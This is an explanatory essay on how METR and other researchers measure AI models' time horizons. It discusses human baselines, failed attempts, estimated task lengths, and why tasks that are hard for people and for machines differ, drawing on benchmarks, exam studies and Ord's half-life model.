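The second treatment gives a minimum time, because the person hadn't finished after 8 hours. The third uses survival analysis, statistical methods that medical researchers developed for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end. Knowing that a patient lived for at least five years is informative even if the patient's full lifespan is unknown.

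We can assume that the logarithms of people's times on this task follow a bell curve. A computer then finds the curve that gives the highest probability to three finishing times of 2, 3 and 9 hours and a fourth of more than 8. The middle of that curve corresponds to about 5.2 hours, which is also the result we would get if the fourth person had finished after about 13 hours.

If the fourth person had given up after one hour instead, the estimate would hardly change, because the other three all needed longer than an hour and we would expect the fourth to as well.

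Leaving failed attempts out of the time estimate can make a hard task look short. If ten people attempt a task, nine fail, and the tenth finishes in an hour, METR's method gives the task a length of one hour. A model that fails this task then seems to fail at something easy, although nine of the ten people failed too.

Kwa justifies leaving failures out anyway by noting that baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Someone who misread the instructions and submitted the wrong file after two hours may have needed only five more minutes. Survival analysis would treat this person as having a normal amount of work left, and so would overestimate how long the task takes. But if people give up mainly when they have no idea how to continue, they probably needed far more time than survival analysis would estimate, and the result would be too short.

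ErnestScribbler re-analysed METR's data and reported on 29 November 2026 that taking people's failed attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. A horizon of 12 hours would become roughly 15 to 18 hours. The horizons rise because the tasks the models passed now count as longer, while the models' results stay the same.

The same re-analysis accounted for the uncertainty in human times, many of which rest on a few attempts, or on an estimate when nobody succeeded. This widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. The doubling times hardly changed, so the treatment of failures matters much more for judging whether a model can do a day's work than for measuring how fast models are improving.

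### The time horizon of a human

METR also scored its human baseliners the way it scores models, including every failed attempt and fitting the same kind of curve. By this measure, people had a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours.

METR calculates the length of a task from the successful attempts alone, so people can fail a task even when they have that much time. If four people try a task and only one succeeds, after six hours, the task is six hours long and the human pass rate is 25%. With enough tasks like this, the curve of human pass rate against task length falls below 50% well before six hours.

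By this measure, AI models overtook METR's baseliners some time ago, since even the first estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon was above two hours. However, the baseliners' fitted success rate fell more slowly than GPT-5's as tasks got longer, and it was higher than GPT-5's on tasks that took people more than about 4.5 hours.

METR gives the human figure little weight because the way it paid people did not encourage the best possible success rate. The baseliners could stop whenever they thought a task wasn't worth more of their time. An employee who has to fix a fault usually can't do that, and instead comes back to it the next morning, asks a colleague, or looks for someone who knows the system. The 1.5 hours therefore measure both how long baseliners kept going and what they were able to do.

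The figure is still a useful check on claims that a machine has passed or failed some human standard. METR's baseliners failed at most four-hour tasks, so a model's 40% success rate on tasks of that length doesn't by itself show that it does worse than people.

### How much do three people per task tell us?

Witkin objects mainly to the size and selection of the sample. The team that built HCAST, the largest part of METR's task suite, recruited 140 people, mainly through the professional networks of METR's employees. The recruits made 563 attempts. METR's first time-horizon paper used 97 of the HCAST tasks and 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. Witkin argues that times from about three people per task, all from the same social network, are not enough to estimate how long software engineers in general would take.

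We can estimate how uncertain a time from three people is by starting from METR's figure for single attempts, a factor of three. If people's times vary independently, and their logarithms follow a bell curve, averaging more people narrows this range:

| People who complete the task | 80% of averages are within a factor of |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 1.2 |

A task that METR lists at four hours based on three people could easily be a two-hour or a seven-hour task. Adding people reduces this kind of error but not the bias from recruiting through METR's contacts. If those people are faster than most engineers, even a precise estimate from 25 of them will be too short.

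Kwa has answered criticism of this kind, though without naming Witkin. He accepts that the horizons are imprecise and that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners, but he defends the long-run trend. Adding random errors to the human times had little effect on the results. He also argues that because the tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, even an error that grew with task length wouldn't change the doubling time much.

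Some arithmetic supports him on this. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings. If the times for the shortest tasks are right and the times for the longest are twice as long as they should be, the true range is about 12 doublings, and a doubling time of seven months becomes about 7.6 months.

His defence is weaker for recent progress, which covers far fewer doublings. For the year to February 2026, the same error at the long end would mean a doubling time of about 4.6 months instead of 3.3. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing this out. Most of the longer tasks have no human times, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

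Witkin is therefore right that METR's hours are not the hours a typical engineer would take, and Kwa doesn't claim that they are. Witkin thinks that for this reason we can learn almost nothing from the graph, whereas Kwa still trusts the long-run trend.

METR collected so little data because of the cost. Kwa wrote in a comment on a post by abstractapplic (2025), *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, that METR had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars and had already spent more than $150,000.

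### Estimates made without timing anyone

Researchers often estimate how long a task takes a person instead of timing people, to save money, especially for long tasks. In METR's January 2026 suite, people had been timed completing only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives this as one reason not to take Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon literally.

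The simplest way to estimate how long a task takes a person is to ask an expert, often someone who helped create the task. These experts know the task well, but they also know the solution, so they might underestimate the time a newcomer needs. It's easy to forget how long it takes to find a fault once you know where it is. Other experts might overestimate the time because they add a generous margin for everything that could go wrong.

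Other researchers ask annotators to sort tasks into time bands. SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI models on fixing bugs in real open-source software, uses four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. Choosing a band is quicker than timing someone doing the task, and annotators may agree on a band when they wouldn't agree on a number of minutes. If the annotator chose the right band, treating every task in the one-to-four-hour band as a two-hour task gives an error of at most a factor of two. The top band has no upper limit, so a task in it could take five hours or fifty.

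The annotators for SWE-bench Verified had to imagine an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. That engineer has more context than METR's baseliners and less than a maintainer. One-hour tasks in SWE-bench Verified and in METR's suite may therefore take the same person different amounts of time.

Researchers have used estimates like these to calculate time horizons in fields other than software, and those trends look similar to METR's. Witkin doesn't accept this as independent support for METR's trend. In a comment on the website of Transformer, which published his article, he says that many of these horizons rest on annotators' guesses and share other weaknesses of METR's tasks. If the studies all share the same flaws, their agreement is only weak evidence that the trends are right.

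AI models can also estimate how long tasks take people. Anthropic's Economic Index does this for conversations with Claude, and a method called BRIDGE infers human times from which tasks AI models pass and fail. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) applies automated estimates to requests to Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, and measures a task's complexity by the time an experienced human would need. Between January and June 2026, the share of individual users who sent at least one request for a task estimated at more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold.

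The estimates by Johnston and colleagues have a correlation of 0.65 with the times of fast human solvers and 0.69 with rated difficulty, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall in perfect step and 0 would mean no such relationship. So the estimates are much better than chance at telling long tasks from short ones, but they make many mistakes on individual tasks.

A correlation also can't show whether the estimates are right on average. Suppose three tasks take one, two and four hours, and the model's estimates are two, four and eight. The correlation is 1, although every estimate is twice the true time. If the Codex estimates had this fault, the growth in long requests would still be real, but the eight-hour threshold would really be a four-hour threshold.

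The Codex figures also describe what people asked for, and a request for an eight-hour task doesn't show that the agent completed it. "An experienced human" could mean a newcomer to the project or its maintainer, whose speeds may differ by more than a factor of five.

### What a fair human baseline needs

Chaz Firestone, a psychologist who studies vision, argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers who compare people with machines should distinguish between competence and performance in both. Competence is what a person or machine knows or is able to do, and performance is what they do in a particular test. Someone who knows the answer may still fail a test because the screen went blank too soon or they misunderstood the question. Psychologists have long used this distinction to avoid underestimating young children and animals.

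He suggests three ways to make a comparison fairer. Researchers can give the machine people's limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or choose different tests that suit each of them. His examples come mostly from vision. Some image-recognition systems label a picture that looks like random static as an everyday object, which seems absurd to people, who can call it static. But these systems have to choose from a fixed list of labels, which may not include "static". When experimenters made people choose from the machine's labels, they often picked the same one it had, so part of the apparent difference came from the options available to each.

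METR's method mostly puts people under the same limitations as the model. Newcomers to a project know as little about it as the model does at the start, and they often work in the same software environment. This is a reasonable way to compare people and models on an isolated problem, but a poor way to measure what an experienced employee can do. The 1.5-hour human horizon has the same weakness, because the people it measures could give up on a task, and many of them may have been able to finish it.

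Researchers can make these limits visible by reporting how they obtained their human results. In 2025, Kevin Wei and co-authors published a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They used it to review 115 existing baselines and found that many studies neither measured human performance rigorously enough nor documented it well enough to support claims that a model is better than people.

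Suppose a software company wants to know whether an agent could take over bug fixes from the people who maintain its code. A fair baseline would be the time those maintainers take to fix a random sample of recent bugs. They would use their usual tools and earn their normal salary, so they'd have no reason to hurry or to stretch the work. The agent would get the same documentation, and reviewers would judge all the fixes by the same standard without knowing who had made them.

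The company should also set the time limit before anyone starts and record why each unsuccessful attempt ended. If someone stopped because of a fire alarm, the time they had spent still shows that they needed longer than that, and survival analysis can use it. If someone submitted a fix that didn't work, the company needs to know whether they had misunderstood the bug or mistyped one line. METR and its critics disagree about what failed attempts mean, and records like these would let them check how many people gave up because the task was too hard.

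## Are the tasks that are hard for people also hard for machines?

METR's time horizons are useful only if models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. Models do fail more often on software tasks that take people hours than on ones that take seconds. Human difficulty predicts model failure less well when tasks take people about the same time, when they are done through a graphical interface, or when they are exam questions.

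### Software tasks from one second to 30 hours

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the current version of METR's first paper on time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran 16 models about eight times on each task. They compared each task's success rate, averaged over all the models, with the logarithm of the time the task took people. Human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rate, a correlation of about −0.9.

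Averaging over 16 models removes much of the randomness in any one model's results. A single model's results are more uneven. For example, GPT-5 consistently passed some two-hour tasks and consistently failed others.

Charts that group tasks by length hide even more of this unevenness. Take nine invented tasks, three at each of three lengths:

| Human time | Success rates on the three tasks | Average |
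|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 100%, 100%, 40% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 100%, 50%, 0% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 60%, 0%, 0% | 20% |

The three averages fall by 30 points each time the task gets ten times longer, so length explains them perfectly, but it explains only 36% of the variation among the nine separate tasks. The averages are the right guide for a firm that wants to know how many of hundreds of tasks an agent will finish. They are less useful to a firm with one important one-hour task, because the agent may always pass that task or always fail it.

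The wide range of lengths also raises the correlation. Age predicts height very well among people aged 2 to 18, but hardly at all among people aged 30 to 32. METR's first suite contained 66 tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds, 97 HCAST tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours, and seven RE-Bench tasks that take eight hours. These are the success rates of three models on each collection:

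| | Seconds-long tasks | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| o1 | 100% | 54% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% |

One of the seconds-long tasks is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. One of the eight-hour tasks is to write a program that calculates running totals of 100 billion values on a graphics processor as fast as possible. Almost any measure of difficulty would put these two in the same order, so a high correlation across the whole suite is fairly weak evidence that human time is a good measure.

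The collections differ in type of task as well as length. The short tasks are multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions, and the eight-hour tasks are all machine-learning research. Success also drops suddenly at about one minute, where one collection ends and the next begins. Some of the apparent effect of length may therefore come from the type of task.

Kwa and colleagues accept that tasks that take people the same time vary widely in difficulty for models. Luck alone doesn't explain this variation, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The average correlation between two models' results was about 0.73. Models therefore share strengths and weaknesses that human time doesn't capture, and a suite that happens to include long tasks that are easy for models will raise every model's horizon.

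### Three five-minute fixes

This variation is easy to see in the issues from METR's own repository that maintainers fixed so much faster than baseliners. Kwa and colleagues gave the same issues to three models, and the maintainers reviewed the models' work as they would review a colleague's. They gave a fix 1 if they could accept it as it was, 0.75 if they had only quibbles, 0.25 if it first needed minor changes, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework. Three of the tasks took maintainers five minutes each:

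| | Maintainer | Baseliner | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error in a plotting step | 5 min | 81 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Do one half of a request with two unrelated parts | 5 min | 69 min | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The three tasks are about equally hard by either the maintainers' or the baseliners' times, yet the models' average scores on them range from 0 to 1. The comments task was the simplest for the maintainers, but the models never completed it in about 30 runs.

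These are only three tasks, with five to 12 runs per model, and the baseliner did a slightly different version of the second one. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably manage the comments. But METR usually selects tasks that are easy to score automatically, and it did not select these issues that way, so they may be more like ordinary work.

### Everyday work on a computer

Agents do software tasks mostly by reading text and typing commands. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests them on work that people do with a mouse and several open windows, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, bank records and emails. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The agents work from screenshots and have up to 500 steps.

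Two annotators timed each task. The researchers called a task easy for people if it took less than 30 minutes and hard if it took more than two hours. For agents, they used a partial score, which gives credit for each of about 27 checkpoints per task. They called a task easy for agents if the average score of five models was above 0.7 and hard if it was below 0.3.

| Human time | Number of tasks | Hard for agents |
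|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 9 | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 61 | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 38 | 76.3% |

The numbers of tasks in the table come from arithmetic. If the comparison covers all 108 tasks, no other split gives these percentages.

Agents therefore do worse on tasks that take people longer, but a short task isn't necessarily easy for them. Of the nine tasks that were easy for people, one was easy for agents, four were of medium difficulty and four were hard. With so few tasks, a different result on one of them would change the 44.4% by 11 points. The rise from 57.4% to 76.3% is less likely to be due to chance because it involves more tasks.

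The share of hard tasks also depends on which models the researchers average. Three of the seven models tested had partial scores of only about 22%, and any group of five includes at least one of them. If four models score 0.35 on a task and a fifth scores 0.05, the average is 0.29 and the task counts as hard, even though four of the five models scored above the threshold. The researchers describe their thresholds as illustrative.

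Agents rarely completed a whole task correctly, and they did so less often as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any of the longer tasks in the comparison. Agents also took more steps on longer tasks. They used 301 to 450 steps on 18.9% of the tasks that were easy for people and on 42.9% of those that were hard.

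Human time predicted both the agents' effort and whether they would finish, but it was worse at identifying tasks that agents would find easy. *OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that time-horizon trends from software carry over only partly to general computer use, where a moving pop-up can make an agent fail but barely slow a person down.

### One model with many time horizons

METR has also applied its method to other fields. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa wrote that time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would then have a horizon of 1.2 to 3 minutes for work that involves looking at a screen and clicking. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

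We can roughly check the computer-use figure against the newer results. Leading agents score about 80% on the original OSWorld test, whose median task takes people about two minutes. They complete about 22% of the new test's tasks that take people under 45 minutes. If a typical task in that group takes 30 minutes, a METR-style curve with a k of 1 and a 50% horizon of eight minutes fits both results well, predicting 80% at two minutes and 21% at 30. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon on software tasks, about 12 hours, is about 90 times as long.

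This calculation combines two tests with different kinds of tasks, and the 30-minute figure is a guess. It still suggests that the gap METR found was not specific to one test or to 2025 models.

A difference this large means that we can't use human time to rank tasks from different fields by their difficulty for a machine. Suppose a model has a horizon of eight minutes on screen tasks and 12 hours on software tasks, and k is 1 for both. The model has a 29% chance of completing a 20-minute screen task and a 75% chance of completing a four-hour software task, although the software task takes a person 12 times as long.

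### Pay as a measure of difficulty

Price is another measure of how much human work a task needs. SWE-Lancer, a test by OpenAI researchers, uses about 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork, for which clients paid more than $1 million in total. If better-paid jobs take engineers longer, and longer jobs are harder for models, models should fail more often on better-paid jobs. Kwa reports that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. He considers price a decent stand-in for an engineer's hours and still doesn't know why it doesn't predict success.

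Part of the reason may be that price is only a rough guide to time. A client may pay more because a job is urgent, or because few freelancers want it. If the correlation between price and hours were 0.5, the correlation between hours and success were −0.5, and price were linked to success only through hours, we would expect a correlation of only about −0.25 between price and success, which is easy to miss.

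The result is therefore poor evidence that human time doesn't matter for these jobs. It's better evidence against using pay as a stand-in for that time. A firm that expects agents to take over its cheapest software jobs first may be wrong.

### Exam questions

Exams allow a more direct comparison, because examiners have often tried out each question on hundreds of students. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used more than 4,000 such questions from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. More than 300 medical students had tried each question from the licensing exam.

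The researchers gave the questions to 21 models, treated the models as a class of students and fitted the Rasch model to their right and wrong answers. This gave an estimate of each question's difficulty for machines. They compared these estimates with the questions' difficulty for students using a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the questions by difficulty.

| | Rank correlation | Questions that over 90% of models solved | The same, among the third that students found hardest |
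|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT maths | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

All four correlations are positive but weak. In medicine, the share of questions that nearly all the models solved was almost the same among the third that students found hardest as among all the questions, so knowing that students struggled with a question is almost no help in predicting whether a model will. In maths, the students' difficulty is more informative, because the hardest questions were much less likely to be solved by nearly every model.

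Saturation lowers these correlations. Suppose every model solves the eight questions that students find easiest on a ten-question test, and the other two have the same order of difficulty for models as for students. The two groups' results never conflict, but the rank correlation is only 0.70 because the models' results don't rank the eight easy questions. Ties like these probably don't explain a correlation as low as 0.13.

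The choice of models matters too. Even the weakest model in the group, a small version of Llama 2 from 2023, answered 71% of the medical questions correctly, but only 23% of the SAT maths questions. The 21 models therefore vary widely in maths ability but are all strong in medicine.

Other research has found much closer agreement. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) describes a study by Liu and co-authors, who also fitted item response theory to models' answers. The difficulties they obtained from a varied group of models correlated highly with those from people. A varied group includes weak models, which fail often enough to separate easy questions from moderately hard ones. But Li and colleagues also included weak models and still found little agreement, so variety alone doesn't guarantee agreement.

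In the exams that Li and colleagues studied, many questions that were hard for students were easy for models, but the reverse was very rare. Among the third of questions that students found easiest, at most 1.3% were answered incorrectly by more than half of the models. OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, includes tasks that a person finishes in under half an hour but an agent gets mostly wrong.

### Do models know what people find hard?

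A model that solves a question easily could still recognise that students would struggle with it. Li and colleagues tested this separately by showing the models each question with its correct answer and asking how difficult it was. The rank correlation between the models' estimates and the students' results averaged 0.28 across models and tests. The models' estimates agreed more closely with one another than with the students' results, and the more advanced models tended to underestimate the difficulty.

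Scoring higher on the test didn't make a model better at estimating how hard the questions were for students. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly than GPT-4.1, but its estimates had an average correlation of 0.34 with the students' results, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4.1. Telling a model to answer like a weak student didn't help much, because it usually changed the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

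Brant and colleagues found a similar pattern in Brazil's national school-leaving exam. They asked ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions and compared the ratings with the official values. The best models ranked the questions moderately well, but the models systematically underestimated how difficult they were. Ratings were less accurate for questions with pictures or diagrams, possibly in part because the researchers had converted the images to text.

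Economists who use language models to rate the tasks in an occupation may face the same problem, since a model that does a task easily may underestimate the expertise a person needs for it. But the evidence is mixed, because automated time estimates for Codex requests matched human times much better than the models' ratings matched the exam results. It may be easier to judge from a description how long a programming task will take than how many students will choose a wrong answer.

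### Comparing models with children

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models that can process both images and text with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The children and models answered the same multiple-choice questions on maths, vocabulary, sentence understanding, reasoning about other people's beliefs and feelings, completing visual patterns, and mental rotation (recognising a shape after turning it). Each model answered every question at least ten times, with the answer options shuffled each time.

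The six tasks were in a broadly similar order of difficulty for the models and the children, and the agreement was closer for more capable models. But two groups of children agreed with each other much more closely. Tan and colleagues measured this by randomly splitting the children into halves 1,000 times and correlating the halves' scores on the tasks each time. Even the commercial models agreed with the children significantly less than the halves agreed with each other. They did very well on vocabulary, but on mental rotation every model did about as well as random guessing.

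A correlation across six tasks uses only six pairs of numbers, so one unusual task can change it a lot. Comparing single questions within each task uses far more data, and the agreement there was weaker, with most correlations positive but small. In maths, addition was relatively easier for the children and fractions for the models, whose hardest problems involved counting objects in a picture. The children found it easier to rotate flat shapes, while the models did better with three-dimensional ones.

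Two of the commercial models, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every maths question in the comparison right. Tan and colleagues couldn't calculate a correlation for either model, because its scores didn't vary from question to question.

Wrong answers provide information that success rates leave out. On maths, sentence understanding and reasoning about other people, the smallest models tended to choose the same wrong answers as less able children, who were often younger. Larger models' answers were closer to those of more able children. On vocabulary and visual patterns, the match depended more on the particular model than on its size. A model that closely matches people in its overall score, the questions it fails or the mistakes it makes may therefore not match them closely in the other two.

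### How quickly a gap can close

Some researchers design tests to be easy for people and hard for machines. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The foundation reported that the best model scored 0.5% at release, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

Between March and September, the puzzles became much easier for machines but stayed equally hard for people. A comparison of human and machine difficulty therefore applies only to the models tested, and it can go out of date within months. Human times and exam results change much more slowly.

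The score of 0.5% is also weak evidence of how common such gaps are. Kwa and colleagues point out that test designers often select tasks that current models struggle with, which biases comparisons with people. The gap between people and models is therefore near its widest when such a test is introduced, and later models have a lot of room to improve.

The size of the gap also depends on the software around the model. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard setup, which is the same for all models. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model during a long task.

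## Why do people and machines find different tasks hard?

Models fail at some tasks that take a person minutes and finish others that take a person hours. Researchers have proposed several causes, some supported by controlled experiments and others only by plausible explanations and a few striking cases.

### Seeing and moving

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

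Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve the parts of the brain that see and move, and they work so well that we don't notice any effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old. We find it hard because our brains are poorly adapted to it, not because it takes a lot of computation, so a programmer can match us with modest hardware. A programmer who wants a machine to cross a cluttered room as well as we do has to reproduce the much older and larger system for seeing and moving.

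He later estimated, in a 1998 article, that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to do the work of the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes one instruction, so the same computer could instead do about a billion of these multiplications a second.

The pattern Moravec described still exists. Models can complete only short visual computer-use tasks, and they guess on mental rotation problems. It is less clear whether evolution is the reason, because how long ago a skill evolved can explain why people are good at it without explaining why machines are bad at it.

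Image recognition is a good test of Moravec's account, which implies that vision should have stayed hard for machines because it evolved so long ago. In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and were counted correct if any of five guesses matched the label. The best program's error rate fell from about 26% in 2011 to under 4% in 2015, while one person who trained himself on the task got about 5% wrong. Computing power helped, but so did more than a million labelled photographs. Robots have no comparable stock of recorded movements. A shortage of data may therefore explain much of what Moravec attributed to evolution.

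Another objection is that people remember the cases that fit. Suppose we sort 100 tasks by whether they are easy or hard for people and for machines, and 80 of them are easy for both or hard for both. Those 80 are unsurprising, so a discussion of the paradox will draw on the other 20 and make the two rankings look like opposites. Some skills that are very new in evolutionary terms are also exceptions to the pattern. Chess and mathematical research are both recent, but a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, while research mathematics stayed hard for machines for more than 25 years after that.

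### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that we know more than we can tell. Most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. This is known as Polanyi's paradox, and it kept programmers from writing rules for driving in traffic.

Machine learning gets around part of the problem. Programs learned to tell a cat from a fox in the ImageNet photographs by adjusting themselves until their answers matched the labels, without anyone writing a rule. The people who labelled the pictures couldn't have explained that skill. This works when the skill leaves a record, such as labelled pictures, finished translations or working code, but a heating mechanic's sense of how hard to turn a stuck valve leaves almost none.

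A task can also be hard for a model because it lacks context that a person has. A maintainer may know that a customer's software breaks if someone renames a certain file. She could explain this in one sentence, but she never had a reason to write it down. No amount of general training would give a model that fact. It would have to ask, or find a clue in the project's history.

There is some evidence that agents are bad at looking for such clues. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of 63 agent runs and had the impression that the agents struggled in "messier" environments, where feedback was unclear or the agent had to find relevant information itself, but they did not measure this effect. The sample was also small, and the models are old.

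People without context do badly too, as METR's comparison of newcomers with maintainers showed, but employees gain context over time. Lee points out that tasks in real workplaces are often connected to other tasks, and that the goals may change as people work. Someone who did last month's task already has much of the context this month's requires, whereas an agent in a typical test starts every run with only the instructions. This probably makes ordinary office work harder for agents than its individual steps would suggest, but a test made of self-contained tasks can't measure how much harder.

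### Common answers and rare ones

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, mostly from the internet. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that this training should affect everything the model does later. If so, a model should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

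"Embers of Autoregression" (McCoy et al., 2023) tests whether language models do better on a task when the correct answer is a likely sequence of words. One of its tasks is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". To decode it, you move each letter back 13 places, whatever the message is. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It also reversed the order of a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it wasn't.

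A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the letters of the cipher favour the right word over a wrong one by 5 to 1, but the wrong word is 20 times as common in that context. If the model combines both kinds of evidence, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the wrong word. When the right word is also the common one, both kinds of evidence favour it. Real models don't work with explicit odds like these, but GPT-4's mistakes are consistent with this explanation. With a shift of 12, it turned a message about something that was not planned from the beginning into a fluent sentence about the apocalypse.

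The frequency of the task matters as well as the frequency of the answer. In shift ciphers, a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, because people use it to hide spoilers and jokes. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. Someone working on paper would find the two calculations about equally hard.

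These experiments are good evidence for the mechanism because they change the probability of the answer but keep the procedure the same. They are old, but McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of them in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* on o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

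Rarer tasks were still harder for the newer model, o1-preview, but when the tasks were easy it made few extra errors on them. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words correctly 100% of the time, and from the second letters, the rarer task, 99.9% of the time. The second letters took far more tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). When the researchers made sorting harder by starting every word with the same letter, the model again did better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order.

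### Skills that a program can check

Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and the training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. This takes little human effort when a program can check the results, as with a sum or a piece of code that has to pass tests. When success is a matter of judgement, as with a marketing plan, somebody has to read every attempt or build an automated substitute.

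*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) sorts models' answers to arithmetic and maths problems, from before and after this training, into patterns of reasoning. The training mainly made the models use the more successful patterns more often, while the success rate of each pattern sometimes barely changed. Suppose a model has two ways of solving a problem, which work 80% and 30% of the time, and it uses each half the time. It succeeds 55% of the time. If training makes it choose the better one 90% of the time, it succeeds 75% of the time, although it has not become better at either.

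An automatic check shows which of a model's habits work, so it is useful in training. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that this also distorts tests, because tasks whose solutions can be specified precisely and checked automatically are easy both to test and to train on. Test scores would then overstate what models can do on other tasks. In November 2026, METR found that models did worse on the new open-ended tasks, which fits this argument.

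A commenter on the essay replies that METR found similar trends for the messier and tidier tasks in its suite, which would mean that messiness lowers a model's score without slowing its progress. But every task in that suite had an automatic check, so the comparison can't show whether such checks speed up learning.

It is hard to measure how much automatic checking contributes to progress, mainly because checkable tasks differ from other tasks in several ways at once. Programming has tests, but it also has clear instructions and millions of public examples. To isolate the effect of checking, a developer would have to train the same model on two skills with equally good instructions and examples, and withhold the automatic check from one. The training signal from automatic checks is a likely cause of the fast progress in software and maths, but without such an experiment we can't say how much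 of that progress it caused.

### Errors that add up

An AI system that can do every step of a task may still fail at the whole task, because a long task offers more opportunities for a mistake. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, based a simple model of METR's data on this idea.

Suppose that an agent's chance of getting through a stretch of work depends only on how long that stretch would take a person, and that one failure ruins the whole task. A two-hour task is then the same as two one-hour tasks in a row, both of which must succeed. In general, for stretches of length a and b:

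p(a + b) = p(a) × p(b)

The only smoothly declining curves with this property have the form p(t) = c^t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. At the 50% horizon h, c^h = 1/2, which means that c = 2^(−1/h). Substituting this gives:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

In this model, an agent's chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). Radioactive decay follows the same formula, so h is the agent's half-life. The model assumes a constant hazard, which is the chance of failing in the next minute given no failure so far. An agent with a half-life of 240 minutes has a 71% chance of completing a two-hour task, 50% for four hours and 25% for eight. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it has an 80% chance of completing, is about 77 minutes, since 2^(−77/240) ≈ 0.8.

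Under the model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two, because it has to succeed on both days. Ord found that the formula fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, and Ord considered the difference to be within the noise.

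Other results fit a constant hazard less well. Under that assumption, every model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was between a sixth and a quarter. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

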